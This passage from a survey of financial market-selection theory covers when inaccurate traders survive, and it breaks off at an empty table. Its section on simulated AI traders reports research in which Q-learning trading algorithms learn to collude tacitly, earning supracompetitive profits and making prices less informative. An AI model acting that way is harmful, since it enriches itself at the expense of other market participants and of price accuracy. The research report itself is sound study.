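The result depends on what imitators compare. If they compare how satisfied traders were with their results, which takes account of risk as well as return, noise traders gradually disappear. De Long and colleagues preferred to assume that imitators compare returns alone, because investors often mistake a high return for skill. Under either rule, people switch strategies, which differs from market selection, where wealth shifts from some traders to others.

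They also mention that noise traders could persist simply because new ones keep arriving. The survival theorems don't rule this out, because they concern a fixed set of traders over an infinite horizon.

### A group that gains while its members lose

In the 1991 paper, noise traders misjudge how much returns vary. In Blume and Easley's description, each asset's return contains a shock common to all assets and a shock specific to that asset. Accurate traders avoid the asset-specific risk. Noise traders underestimate it and take on too much, which earns them a higher average return but eventually shrinks almost every noise trader's share of wealth. A lucky few grow rich so fast, though, that the group gains "a rising aggregate share of the economy's wealth". De Long and colleagues concluded that noise traders can have a probability close to one of eventually holding a large share of wealth,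 even though they consume more than accurate traders.

Blume and Easley built a simpler market to examine this argument. Each trader bets at even money on her own coin, and the odds never change. Suppose every coin lands heads 60% of the time and all traders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. They then all reinvest the same share of their wealth, so consumption doesn't affect the comparison. Accurate traders put 60% of their investment on heads and 40% on tails. Noise traders, who believe heads has an 80% chance, put 80% on heads and 20% on tails.

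Heads multiplies an accurate trader's wealth by 1.2 and a noise trader's by 1.6, while tails multiplies them by 0.8 and 0.4. The average factor is 1.04 for accurate traders and 1.12 for noise traders, so the noise traders' average wealth grows about 7.7% faster per bet. But a typical noise trader's wealth falls by about 10% per bet relative to an accurate trader's, because the logarithm of that ratio falls by her relative entropy, 0.105.

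After 50 bets, a typical trader has seen 30 heads and 20 tails. With that record, an accurate trader has 2.7 times her original wealth, while a noise trader has 1.5% of hers. Yet if both groups are infinitely large and started equally rich, the noise traders together hold about 98% of all the wealth. More than half of their money belongs to the 1 in 16,000 of them whose coins landed heads at least 43 times.

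### The order of the limits

Blume and Easley object that this reasoning takes two limits in the wrong order. If the number of traders goes to infinity first, every possible run of luck has happened to some trader at each date. The noise group's wealth relative to the accurate group's then equals 1.077 raised to the number of bets, and its share of wealth tends to one.

If the number of traders is fixed and time goes to infinity, the result reverses. Each noise trader's wealth becomes negligible relative to that of any accurate trader, so the noise group's total share tends to zero, however many members it has. Blume and Easley consider this the right calculation because "Infinities do not exist in real economies."

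In the infinite group, most of the wealth belongs to traders whose coins have landed heads about 86% of the time. The chance of having such a record shrinks by about 15% with each further bet, so a finite group eventually has no such traders left.

The reply does not depend on logarithmic utility. Under the betting and saving rules that Blume and Easley derive, a trader with relative risk aversion *γ* and discount factor *β* who gives heads a probability *q* multiplies her wealth by (2*βq*)^(1/*γ*) after heads and by (2*β*(1 − *q*))^(1/*γ*) after tails. The logarithm of a noise trader's relative wealth therefore falls by her relative entropy divided by *γ* per bet. (Blume and Easley's 2008 chapter prints a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*) instead of 1/*γ*. The printed factor turns negative when *γ* is above one, which would make accurate traders vanish.)

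With a relative risk aversion of two, a typical noise trader falls behind by about 5% per bet instead of 10%. But noise traders as a group no longer have the higher average wealth, because people this cautious save less when they expect high returns. The group's share of wealth therefore shrinks from the start, even if the group is infinitely large.

### Large markets and realistic horizons

Blume and Easley are right about the limit, but a large group of noise traders can take a long time to reach it. The table shows roughly how many bets the noise group makes before it falls behind in a typical run of the logarithmic example.

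| Traders in each group | Bets until the noise group falls behind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 175 |
| 1 million | 430 |
| 1 billion | 690 |

Until then, the infinite group is the better guide to which side is ahead. After that, the noise traders' share of the wealth falls quickly, and by the thousandth bet a million of them typically hold less than a trillionth of it. If each bet took a year, their lead would last four centuries, but with one bet every trading day it would last less than two years. Milder mistakes prolong the lead. If the noise traders put the chance at 70% instead of 80%, a million of them would stay ahead for several times as many bets.

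Massari's result that lucky traders can displace skilled ones, even when prices respond to trading, also holds approximately in large finite markets. Suppose a coin's odds are drawn at random from a list of 100. A hundred skilled traders know the list and learn which odds are correct, while each of a hundred unskilled traders always believes in a different item on it. If everyone has a relative risk aversion of one half, Massari's formula implies that the skilled traders' combined share of consumption settles at about 1%, and nearly all the rest goes to the one unskilled trader who happens to be right. The skilled traders still technically survive because their share doesn't fall to zero.

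The 1991 argument also works only if noise traders' luck is independent. If they all bet on the same coin, a million of them do no better than one, and their wealth relative to the accurate traders' typically halves about every seven bets. The 1990 argument, by contrast, works only if noise traders share their mistakes. If their errors about many small assets were independent, sophisticated investors could correct the prices at little risk by spreading their money across those assets. A real market may contain both kinds of mistake, but the two results cannot simply be combined.

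The assumption about prices is a more serious weakness. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, call it unreliable because even traders with very little wealth can move prices. In the coin example, the noise group ends up with almost all the wealth while the odds stay at even money, so someone outside the market must keep offering odds that are too generous. If buying pushed the price of each heads security up to its correct value of 0.60, the noise group's average advantage would disappear, however many members it had, and a typical noise trader would still fall behind by about 10% per bet.

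## The case that accurate and inaccurate traders coexist

On a third view, accurate and inaccurate traders can coexist because a trading strategy can earn more when few people use it and less when many do. Accurate traders make money from other people's mistakes, so their profits shrink as mistakes become scarcer. If accuracy also costs something, then once enough traders are accurate, the extra profit no longer covers the cost, and the market settles at a mixture of traders. Economists who hold this view often compare markets to ecologies, in which the success of one species depends on the numbers of the others.

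### Why uninformed traders persist

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out a contradiction in the idea that prices reflect everything anyone could find out. If prices did, nobody would earn a return on research, so nobody would do any. But then prices would contain no information, and somebody could profit by doing some research.

Their model has a risky asset whose return is the sum of two random parts. A trader can pay a cost *c* to learn the first part in advance, but nobody can foresee the second. Traders who don't pay see only the price. They understand how prices normally relate to returns, so they treat a high price as a sign that informed traders have good news. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, so they can't tell whether the price is high because of good news or because few units are for sale.

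Each additional informed trader makes the price more revealing, which reduces the benefit of paying. Traders therefore switch until informed and uninformed traders have the same expected utility. At that point, the share of the first part's variance that nobody can infer from the price is

(*e*²ᵃᶜ − 1)/*n*

where *a* measures aversion to risk and *n* is the variance of the first part divided by the variance of the second.

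Suppose *a* is 1, both parts have a variance of 1, and information costs 0.1. The price then leaves out 22% of what informed traders know. If the supply has a standard deviation of 0.16, 30% of traders pay for information. If it doubles, 60% pay, and the extra informed trading exactly offsets the extra noise, so the price is as informative as before. At the original standard deviation, halving the cost of information raises the informed share from 30% to 47%, but more than half of traders still don't pay.

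These uninformed traders draw the right conclusions from the price, so they are not mistaken, and they save the cost of research. The model also covers a single period, and how much a trader buys does not depend on her wealth, so equal utility does not guarantee that both groups keep their share of wealth over time. Emanuela Sciubba studied that question in 2005 and, according to Blume and Easley, found that uninformed traders do not vanish in an economy of this kind when informed traders pay for their information.

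The coin market from earlier sections suggests why. Suppose the chance of heads each period is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, and some traders with logarithmic utility pay to find out which. Their information is worth about 2% of their wealth per period against a trader who always believes 50%. If it costs 1%, they drive that trader out. A trader who pays nothing and infers the odds from the price is harder to beat, because the price is close to the true odds once informed traders hold nearly all the wealth. She then bets almost as well as they do without paying the fee, so her share of wealth grows.

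Blume and Easley also describe a different setting, a 2003 example by George Mailath and Alvaro Sandroni, in which better-informed traders drive out less-informed ones under some conditions. The outcome depends on the amount of noise as well as the quality of the information.

### Markets as ecologies

William Brock and Cars Hommes applied similar reasoning to forecasting rules in 1998. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes their framework as one in which traders keep revising their choice of rule based on past performance. For example, analyzing a company takes more effort than following the trend in its share price. When the price is close to the company's value, analysis gains little, so traders switch to following the trend. They then push the price away from the value, and analysis becomes profitable again. Brock and Hommes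 showed that such switching can make prices fluctuate chaotically.

In 2002, J. Doyne Farmer described markets as an ecology of strategies. In a 2021 paper, he, Maarten Scholl and Anisoara Calinescu simulated a market of value investors, trend followers and noise traders. Each strategy's return depended on how much wealth was invested in each of the three, and chance kept prices away from their efficient level for long periods.

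The best-known name for the ecological view is the adaptive markets hypothesis, which Andrew Lo introduced in 2004. His "species" are groups of participants who behave alike, such as pension funds, market makers and hedge funds. When many participants compete for few opportunities, as in the market for ten-year US Treasury notes, prices reflect relevant information very quickly. The market for Italian Renaissance paintings has fewer competitors and is less efficient. Strategies can also decline and recover. Betting that announced takeovers would be completed stopped being profitable for some time after 2001, and became popular again when mergers increased.

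Lo's hypothesis implies that markets are more efficient at some times than at others, and Hashimoto and colleagues list several studies that found this. These findings only weakly support the hypothesis, because almost any theory in which traders learn and conditions change implies the same thing. The hypothesis also does not predict which traders will survive or in what proportions, which requires a more specific model.

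### A model with two types of trader

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, offers a simple one. A share *x* of traders are relatively rational and follow disciplined rules. The others are heuristic traders, who rely on emotion, rules of thumb or trends. Their payoffs are

*π*ᵣ = *a* + *b*(1 − *x*) − *κ*ᵣ for rational traders, and

*π*ₙ = *c* + *dx* − *κ*ₙ for heuristic traders.

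Here *a* and *c* are baseline payoffs, and each *κ* is a trading cost, such as fees, delays or the effort of analysis. A rational trader gains *b*(1 − *x*) from other people's mispricing, and this gain grows with the share of heuristic traders. A heuristic trader gains *dx* from rational traders, who make it easier to trade and keep prices closer to their proper values.

Each type grows in proportion to its payoff, which gives the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

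rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*π*ᵣ − *π*ₙ)

The mixture stops changing when the payoffs are equal. If *θ* is the advantage that rational traders have when they are very rare, *a* + *b* − *c* − (*κ*ᵣ − *κ*ₙ), this happens at *x* = *θ*/(*b* + *d*). The market settles there from any starting mixture if

0 < *θ* < *b* + *d*.

The condition requires each type to do better than the other when rare. Only the difference between the two trading costs matters, so an equal tax on everyone would not change the long-run mix of traders.

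In Zhang's example, both baseline payoffs are 1, *b* is 1 and *d* is 0.6. Rational trading costs 0.4 and heuristic trading costs nothing. Then *θ* is 0.6, and the share of rational traders settles at 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. Zhang also considers a market in which each type harms the other, with *b* at −1 and *d* at −0.6, and only heuristic traders pay the cost of 0.4. The table compares the payoffs.

| Rational share | Types help each other: rational payoff | Heuristic payoff | Types harm each other: rational payoff | Heuristic payoff |
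|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 37.5% | 1.225 | 1.225 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.48 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In both markets, the two types earn equal payoffs when 37.5% of traders are rational. But when the types harm each other, rational traders earn more and take over if their share starts above 37.5%, and heuristic traders do if it starts below. A small difference in the starting share, such as 37% instead of 38%, can therefore change which type takes over.

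Zhang applies the model to AI, which makes disciplined trading cheaper. If AI cut the cost of rational trading in the first market from 0.4 to zero, the rational share would rise to 62.5%. Heuristic traders would disappear only if their costs were at least 0.6 higher than those of rational traders. Zhang adds that AI could change the signs of *b* and *d*. If many traders used similar data and models, they could crowd into the same trades, as quantitative funds did in August 2007, and a stable mixture could become a tipping threshold. Zhang assumes *b* and *d*, so the model does not explain when this would happen.

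### Assumed and derived dynamics

Blume and Easley had objected to models of this kind in 2008. They wrote that in a typical paper, a trader's gain depends on her own rule and everyone else's, and the replicator equation then determines how common each rule becomes. They suspected that theorists choose this equation "simply because it is there". It might describe how people imitate one another, but only under special assumptions about what they can observe. In well-developed financial markets, they expected wealth to move between traders much faster than ideas do.

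Zhang's example shows the danger of assuming payoffs instead of deriving them from trades. Rational traders gain *b*(1 − *x*) each from other people's mispricing, but the heuristic traders' payoff includes no matching loss. If the heuristic traders bear that loss, which is *bx* each, their payoff in the first market falls from 1 + 0.6*x* to 1 − 0.4*x*. This is below the rational traders' payoff of 1.6 − *x* at every mixture, so the rational traders take over. Zhang could reply that *d* already allows for these losses, but then the benefits that rational traders bring to heuristic traders would have to be 1.6 times the money they take from them.

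Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, partly answered Blume and Easley by deriving the replicator equation from trade, without requiring traders to imitate each other. If traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, each outcome multiplies a trader's share of consumption by the probability she gave that outcome, divided by the market's probability. Wealth changed in the same way in the coin market, where a head multiplied the accurate trader's share by 0.6/0.55. This rule is a replicator equation in which the payoff is the accuracy of a forecast.

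However, Norman's result does not justify Zhang's payoffs. If the true odds are fixed, the most accurate trader still wins. For accurate and inaccurate traders to coexist indefinitely, the odds must depend on who holds the wealth. Inflation, for example, depends partly on what people expect it to be.

In one of Norman's examples, restated for a coin, one trader believes that heads has a 60% chance and the other believes 40%. The true chance always matches the belief of whichever trader is richer. The richer trader therefore pulls further ahead on average, so equal wealth is a tipping point. If the true chance instead matched the poorer trader's belief, the poorer trader would catch up on average, and both would survive. Selection through trade can therefore produce both of Zhang's outcomes, but only when beliefs affect the events that people bet on.

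### Lucky traders and accurate prices

Massari's urn market is also relevant to the ecological view, because prices became accurate even though lucky traders displaced skilled ones. Drawing balls from his urn is statistically the same as picking a chance of red at random between zero and one, then using that chance for every draw. The skilled traders have to learn this chance as the balls appear, while one unskilled trader happens to believe the correct value from the start.

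Massari calls a trader lucky if her beliefs fit events as well as the true probabilities do, even though the chance of this was zero. In the long run, the lucky trader and the skilled traders agree about the next ball, because the urn holds so many balls that one more hardly changes the mix. Adding a ball to an urn of 1,000 changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The price of a bet on the next draw is therefore right whichever of them has the money.

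Massari's formulas also imply a case in which the two groups coexist. After *t* periods, the skilled group's consumption relative to the unskilled group's is roughly proportional to *t* raised to the power (*γ* − 1)/(2*γ*), where *γ* is everyone's relative risk aversion. If *γ* is one half, this ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*. If *γ* is above one, the skilled traders drive out the unskilled. Both groups keep a steady share forever only if *γ* is exactly one, which is logarithmic utility. Accurate prices in this market do not require that exact value.

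### Traders who partly follow the market

Earlier sections mostly assumed that traders ignore each other's opinions. Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, studied traders who compromise between their own fixed view and the market's. A trader who gives her own view a weight of *α* believes in the probability

(1 − *α*) × market's probability + *α* × own view.

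A trader with logarithmic utility who defers to the market makes the same bets as one who follows fractional Kelly, so deference to the market can look the same as cautious betting.

In their main example, a coin is fair. A pessimist's own view is that heads has a 40% chance, and an optimist's is that it has a 70% chance. The outcome for the traders depends on how much weight each gives her own view.

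| Pessimist's *α* | Optimist's *α* | Who survives | Price of the heads security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | pessimist | settles at 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | both | stays close to 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | pessimist | settles at 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.2 | both | keeps moving, and is no more accurate on average than 0.40 |

The second row shows how deference to the price keeps both traders in the market. If the pessimist held almost all the wealth, the price and her belief would both be about 0.40. The optimist, who moves most of the way toward the price, would believe 0.46, which is closer to the truth, so he would gain wealth. If he held almost all the wealth, the price would be about 0.70, and the pessimist would gain because her belief of 0.64 would be closer to the truth than his. Neither can therefore end up with almost all the wealth. The two are equally accurate when the price is 0.4875 and the pessimist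 has about 71% of the wealth.

The price is then more accurate than either trader's own view. Dindo and Massari proved that, if the truth lies between the traders' views, the price's average error tends to zero as such traders give less and less weight to their own views. But at least one trader must still give some weight to her own view, because nothing would determine the price if everyone only copied it.

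The traders who coexist here are all wrong. If an equally patient trader who knew the coin was fair joined the market, the price would move to 0.50 and the others would vanish. They would vanish slowly, because deferring to the price keeps their errors small. At a price of 0.50, the pessimist in the second row believes 48%, and her wealth relative to the accurate trader's halves only about every 870 periods.

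### AI traders in simulated markets

In recent work, AI traders learn their strategies instead of following ones fixed in advance. Hashimoto and colleagues trained one neural network to trade for simulated traders with different levels of risk aversion, patience and information. The traders developed distinct roles, but they specialized less and had lower total utility when the researchers removed the differences in preferences. The simulated prices also had realistic features, such as occasional extreme moves and periods of high volatility.

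Hashimoto and colleagues see this as a working version of Lo's hypothesis. However, they partly built the cooperation into the design. Besides rewarding traders for their own results, they penalized them when the market became hard to trade in or when the price stayed away from the asset's fundamental value, and real traders face no such penalties.

Mistakes can also be profitable when AI traders all make them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators who know an asset's value and use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. The speculators earned more than they would have by competing, although they had no way to communicate. In markets with little noise and inefficient prices, they learned to trade gently and to punish any large price move with a period of aggressive trading.

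In other markets, the speculators reached collusive profits through a bias in learning. The algorithm drops an aggressive strategy that loses money through bad luck, and may never learn that it was good, but it keeps using a strategy that does well through good luck until the luck averages out. Aggressive strategies have the most variable results, so all the speculators end up trading too cautiously, which leaves more profit for each of them and makes prices less informative. All the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helps collusion, though the researchers say collusion doesn't require this.

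AI traders can also interfere with each other. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, trained one, two or five AI traders at a time on simulated versions of ten US stocks. They estimated the rest of the demand for each stock from real investors' holdings, and compared the AI traders with rational traders who know exactly how the market works. The table gives average returns per period in some of these markets.

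| Number of traders | Combined wealth, relative to the stock's total value | Rational traders' return | AI traders' return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.2% | −1.8% |

A lone AI trader with little money earns most of what a rational trader would. Five AI traders that together hold 10% of the wealth lose money where rational traders would make it. This is partly because each AI trader tries out random portfolios while it learns. These trades move the price for reasons unrelated to the stock, which distorts the results the others learn from. To measure this effect, Gufler and colleagues trained one AI trader alongside four rational traders, then tested it against AI opponents. It ended each period with 2.8% more than an AI trader that had trained with four other AI traders.

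Interference explains only part of the AI traders' shortfall. In the market with five traders and 10% of the wealth, they fell short of the rational traders by 3.0 percentage points. They had difficulty finding the best reply even to opponents who had stopped experimenting, which added 2.9 points to the gap. Their opponents' experiments added another 1.0. The gap shrank by 0.9 points because AI opponents leave more opportunities unexploited than rational ones do.

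That last figure fits the ecological view, since a skilled trader earns more when her rivals are less skilled. The AI traders also made returns less predictable, but by less than rational traders would have. They absorbed almost none of the temporary shocks to a stock's supply, whereas five rational traders would have reduced the effect on its price by 15%. Gufler and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may exaggerate how much real trading systems experiment in live markets. They also fix the AI traders' relative wealth in each experiment, so their results do not show which traders would survive.

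Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, assume that human traders receive private signals about an asset while AI traders learn only from prices. They prove that the AI traders come to behave like the uninformed but rational traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model of costly information. Because the AI traders all learn the same strategy, each one's profit falls toward zero as their number grows.

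The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders in this model. Even humans who ignore what prices reveal earn more if there is a lot of noise trading, because the AI traders can then learn little from prices. When there is little noise, the AI traders earn more than these unsophisticated humans only if private signals are moderately precise. Very precise signals give the humans more information than the price reveals, and very poor ones put too little information into the price for the AI traders to use. The humans' advantage depends on the assumption that only they have private signals, so it may not hold against an AI system that does its own research.

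## Whether saving and attitudes to risk can outweigh accuracy

Blume and Easley's theorem that attitudes to risk do not affect survival requires total resources to stay below a fixed limit. Most economies grow, and without that limit a trader's survival depends on her relative risk aversion as well as her patience and accuracy. An accurate trader can then lose her whole share to a mistaken one who is just as patient. Mistaken traders can also survive or win without growth, even when everyone has the same preferences, if people's dislike of risk differs from their reluctance to postpone consumption.

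### Relative risk aversion in a growing economy

The derivation starts from the same condition as before. In a complete market, the ratio of two traders' marginal utilities changes at an average rate equal to the gap between their survival indices. Suppose each trader has constant relative risk aversion *γ*, so her marginal utility is *c*^(−*γ*). Her consumption *c* is her share *s* of a total that grows at a log rate of *g* per period. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives, apart from a constant and short-run luck,

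*γ*₂ log *s*₂ − *γ*₁ log *s*₁ = *t* × (trader 2's index − trader 1's index)

where each trader's index is now

log *β* − relative entropy − *γg*.

As in the original proof, the trader with the lower index vanishes, here because her rival's share cannot exceed one. Each unit of relative risk aversion therefore costs a trader the economy's log growth rate. (Blume and Easley write the last term as (1 − *γ*)*g*, which adds the same amount to everyone's index.)

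Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. An accurate trader has a relative risk aversion of two, and an equally patient rival who believes the chance is 50% has a relative risk aversion of one. The table leaves out log *β*, which is the same for both.

| Growth per period | Accurate trader's index | Mistaken trader's index | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −0.0201 | accurate |
| 1% | −0.0199 | −0.0301 | accurate |
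| 2% | −0.0396 | −0.0399 | accurate, barely |
| 3% | −0.0591 | −0.0497 | mistaken |

The two indices are equal when growth is 2.03%, so at about that rate, one unit less of relative risk aversion makes up for believing a probability is 50% when it is really 60%. Larger errors require larger differences in patience or risk aversion. A trader who has the odds backwards and believes 40% could not make up for her error by being more patient than a rival with a discount factor of 0.95. In an economy growing at 2%, she could still win if her relative risk aversion were at least 4.1 units lower than that rival's.

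A shrinking economy has the opposite effect. If total consumption falls by 3% a period, a mistaken trader with a relative risk aversion of two drives out an accurate trader whose relative risk aversion is one.

### Why this is about postponing consumption

Blume and Easley point out that the same calculation works in an economy without any risk, so this result need not be a reward for taking risks, even though stocks usually pay more than safe assets. They call the label "risk aversion" misleading here. In these utility functions, *γ* also measures how reluctant a person is to let her consumption differ between one date and another.

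Suppose total consumption grows by 2% every period and everybody knows it. Two traders both have a discount factor of 0.95, but one has a *γ* of two and the other has a *γ* of one. People who expect to be richer later would like to spend some of that money now, so the interest rate has to be high enough to stop them. If the trader with a *γ* of two holds nearly all the wealth, the interest rate has to be about 9.5%.

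At that rate, the trader with a *γ* of one chooses to lend. She consumes little at first, but her consumption grows by 4% a period, twice as fast as the economy. As her share rises, the interest rate falls toward 7.4%. The other trader's consumption then grows by only 1% a period, so his share of the economy tends to zero even though he keeps getting richer.

Neither trader has taken any risk, and the winner was only more willing to delay consumption. In a shrinking economy, people want to save for leaner times, and the trader who most wants steady consumption saves the most.

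### Yan's survival index

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied an economy whose growth varies randomly from year to year, with investors who disagree about its average. An investor survives if and only if he has the lowest survival index, because Yan's index counts disadvantages. It has the same parts as the extended index with the sign reversed:

rate of time preference + *γ* × average log growth + ½ × (error in beliefs)²

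The rate of time preference measures impatience. The error is the amount by which the investor misjudges average growth, divided by the standard deviation of growth. Half the square of this error is the relative entropy of his beliefs.

When investors have identical preferences, those with incorrect beliefs still vanish, although Yan's calibrations suggest this takes an extremely long time. But an investor with badly mistaken beliefs can come to dominate if preferences differ "even slightly".

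The difference in risk aversion or time preference needed to offset a mistake depends on the mistake's size. Suppose log growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 2%. An investor who overestimates it by 0.2 percentage points has an error of 0.1, which adds 0.005 to his index. He can offset this with either a relative risk aversion 0.25 lower than his rival's or a rate of time preference half a percentage point lower. If he overestimates growth by half a percentage point, he needs a relative risk aversion about 1.6 lower or a rate of time preference about 3.1 points lower. People plausibly differ by this much, though the difference is not small.

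Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, extended Yan's model to traders who learn about growth and who judge their consumption against a standard of living that rises with the economy. Again only one trader survives, and in a growing economy lower "effective" risk aversion helps a trader survive. If a trader's *γ* is above one, caring more about the standard lowers her effective risk aversion. For example, if her *γ* is three and the standard rises half as fast as the economy, in logarithms, she saves as if her *γ* were two, because she will need more consumption later to feel equally well off.

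### When risk aversion rises with wealth

So far the mistaken trader has needed different preferences from her rival to survive. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) asked in *Market Selection* when she could survive with the same preferences. They proved that she does not survive if either total resources or relative risk aversion stays within fixed bounds. So if everyone has the same constant relative risk aversion, she does not survive even when total resources grow without limit.

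As before, the ratio of the two traders' marginal utilities grows without limit as their forecasts diverge. If relative risk aversion is bounded, the ratio of their consumption must also grow without limit. If relative risk aversion rises fast enough with consumption, a small proportional difference in consumption is enough.

For example, suppose that above a low level of consumption, each extra unit cuts a trader's marginal utility to 37% of its previous level. The gap in log marginal utility between two traders then equals the gap in units consumed. If a coin has a 60% chance of heads, a trader who believes the chance is 50% falls behind a trader with accurate beliefs by about 0.02 units a period, or 20 units after a thousand periods. If total consumption started at one unit and grew by 2% a period, it would by then be about 400 million units, and each trader would consume almost exactly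 half.

Wealth makes the accurate trader more cautious, which keeps her from pulling away from the others. Oddly, the same mechanism also evens out consumption among traders who share the same beliefs. Kogan and colleagues proved that if relative risk aversion rises without limit in a growing economy, such traders end up consuming equal shares even when they start with very unequal wealth. Anyone who uses this kind of utility to explain why mistaken traders survive must also accept that inequality disappears by itself.

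Kogan and colleagues call constant relative risk aversion a "knife-edge" case. In one of their examples, relative risk aversion is (1 + *x*) raised to a power *α*, where *x* is consumption. The mistaken trader vanishes if *α* is zero or negative and survives if *α* is even slightly positive.

That result holds in the limit, and it can be a poor guide to earlier periods. For example, when *α* is 0.01, with the same coin and 2% growth from a starting total of one unit, the mistaken trader's share typically falls for about 5,000 periods, to less than a billionth of a billionth of the total. It then recovers and is close to one half after 50,000 periods. She survives by the formal definition, but her share is negligible for thousands of periods.

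### A market without saving

An earlier paper by Kogan and colleagues left out the choice of how much to save. Its traders start with equal wealth, invest until a final date and only then consume. They have the same constant relative risk aversion *γ*, but one of them misjudges the growth of the stock's dividend by *η* times its variance.

If *γ* is above one, an optimist drives out the accurate trader as long as *η* is below 2(*γ* − 1), while pessimists and more extreme optimists are driven out themselves. With a *γ* of two and a standard deviation of 18% a year, an optimist can overestimate growth by up to 6.5 percentage points a year and still drive out the accurate trader.

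In the infinite-horizon theorem, the effect of the constant *K*, which reflects the traders' starting positions, fades over time. But here the traders choose their bets with the final date in mind, and the corresponding constant grows exponentially with the horizon. A moderate optimist bids up claims that pay off in good times, so the accurate trader sells them and keeps more claims that pay off in bad times. Good times are more likely, so the optimist usually ends up richer.

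This gives some support to De Long and colleagues, although they assumed that a trader with little wealth has no effect on prices. Kogan and colleagues tried that assumption in their own model and found that it gives some wrong answers. With a *γ* of two, it implies that both traders survive if *η* is between about 1.3 and 4. In fact, the optimist wins if *η* is below 2, and the accurate trader wins if *η* is above 2.

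### Losing the money but still moving prices

Traders can still affect prices after losing nearly all their wealth. In the main example, traders have logarithmic utility and the stock's dividend grows by 12% a year, but a pessimist believes it shrinks by about 1% a year and so bets heavily on terrible outcomes. After 20 years of a 30-year market, on a typical path, he has 0.56% of the accurate trader's wealth, yet he still holds a substantial share of the claims that pay off in the worst cases.

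The prices of those claims are easy to move. Kogan and colleagues calculate that a dollar spent on claims to a particular outcome moves their price in inverse proportion to total consumption in that outcome, so if consumption would be a hundred times lower, the same dollar moves the price a hundred times as far. People also value these claims highly because goods would be so scarce. The claims account for much of the value of a safe bond, and the stock's price in this market is measured in bonds.

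The pessimist can affect the stock's volatility long after his share of the wealth has become tiny. When the market runs for 400 years, he typically has about six trillionths of his rival's wealth after 100 years, but the stock's volatility is still 90% a year, compared with 18% without him. His influence typically fades only after a third of the 400 years. If the market ran longer, his influence would still last for about a third of the time.

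These figures come from an extreme pessimist and a stock that pays nothing until the final date. In their 2009 paper, where people consume throughout, Kogan and colleagues used a stricter test, asking whether the mistaken trader still affects the relative prices of consumption at dates a fixed distance apart. He does not if relative risk aversion is bounded, but they note that he might still affect the prices of some long-lived assets, whose value can depend on rare events far in the future.

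With unbounded relative risk aversion, a trader's wealth and influence on prices can differ even under the stricter test. Two traders with the same constant absolute risk aversion split each shock to total consumption equally, however unequal their wealth. In one example, a mistaken trader's consumption fluctuates within fixed limits while the economy grows, so his share of total consumption tends to zero. He still absorbs half of certain swings in total consumption. Without him, the accurate trader would absorb them all, and they would affect prices more. Kogan and colleagues had to design a special path for total consumption to get this result, so it shows only that such a case is possible.

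A trader can also survive without affecting prices in the long run. Under the original theorem, a trader who has to estimate the odds from scratch is driven out by a rival who knows them. But if relative risk aversion rises fast enough with wealth, she ends up consuming half of everything. Her forecasts become almost identical to her rival's, so she has no lasting effect on prices.

### Separating risk aversion from saving

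Ordinary utility functions use one number for two traits, so a person who dislikes gambles must also dislike uneven consumption over time, as the riskless example showed. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) uses Epstein–Zin preferences, also called recursive preferences, in which *γ* measures only the dislike of risk and a second number, *ρ*, measures the reluctance to shift consumption between dates. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution is 1/*ρ*. A person with a *γ* of five and a *ρ* of 0.67 is wary of gambles but quite willing to wait for a good return.

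Borovička modelled two traders with identical preferences and different fixed beliefs about growth. To find out who survives, he worked out whether a trader who has lost almost everything would recover. Her rival then sets prices alone, and she recovers if her wealth grows faster than his at those prices. Both traders survive if each would recover in this position, but if neither would, whoever gets far enough ahead drives out the other.

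QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on the paper, works through an example in which growth has a standard deviation *σ* of 0.02. An optimist overestimates average growth by *ωσ*, with *ω* equal to 0.25, which comes to half a percentage point. Her rival is accurate. When she has almost nothing left, the growth of her wealth relative to his is the sum of three terms:

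- risk premium: *ωσ*
- volatility: −(*ω*/*γ*)(*σ* + *ω*/(2*γ*))
- saving: ((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)(*ωσ* + *ω*²/(2*γ*))

The first term is the extra return the optimist earns by holding more of the risky asset, which pays more on average. A more risk-averse optimist buys less of the asset, but the risk premium is higher in a more risk-averse market, and the two effects cancel.

The volatility term measures how much large bets reduce compound growth, as with the 40% stake on the coin. She invests 1 + 12.5/*γ* times her wealth in the risky asset and borrows the difference. That is 13.5 times if *γ* is one, and 3.5 times if *γ* is five.

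The saving term depends on the return she expects, which is higher than her rival's because she thinks she has found a bargain. If *ρ* is below one, people save more when they expect a higher return. If *ρ* is above one, they save less, since they feel richer and spend some of the expected gain. If *ρ* is one, the two reactions cancel. In an earlier draft, Borovička (2013) says a trader who saves enough to make up for poor investments can "outsave" her extinction.

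The table applies these formulas with *ρ* at 0.67. Its last two columns of figures show how fast each trader's wealth would grow per period, relative to the other's, if that trader were close to extinction.

| *γ* | Risk premium | Volatility | Saving | Optimist's total | Accurate trader's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
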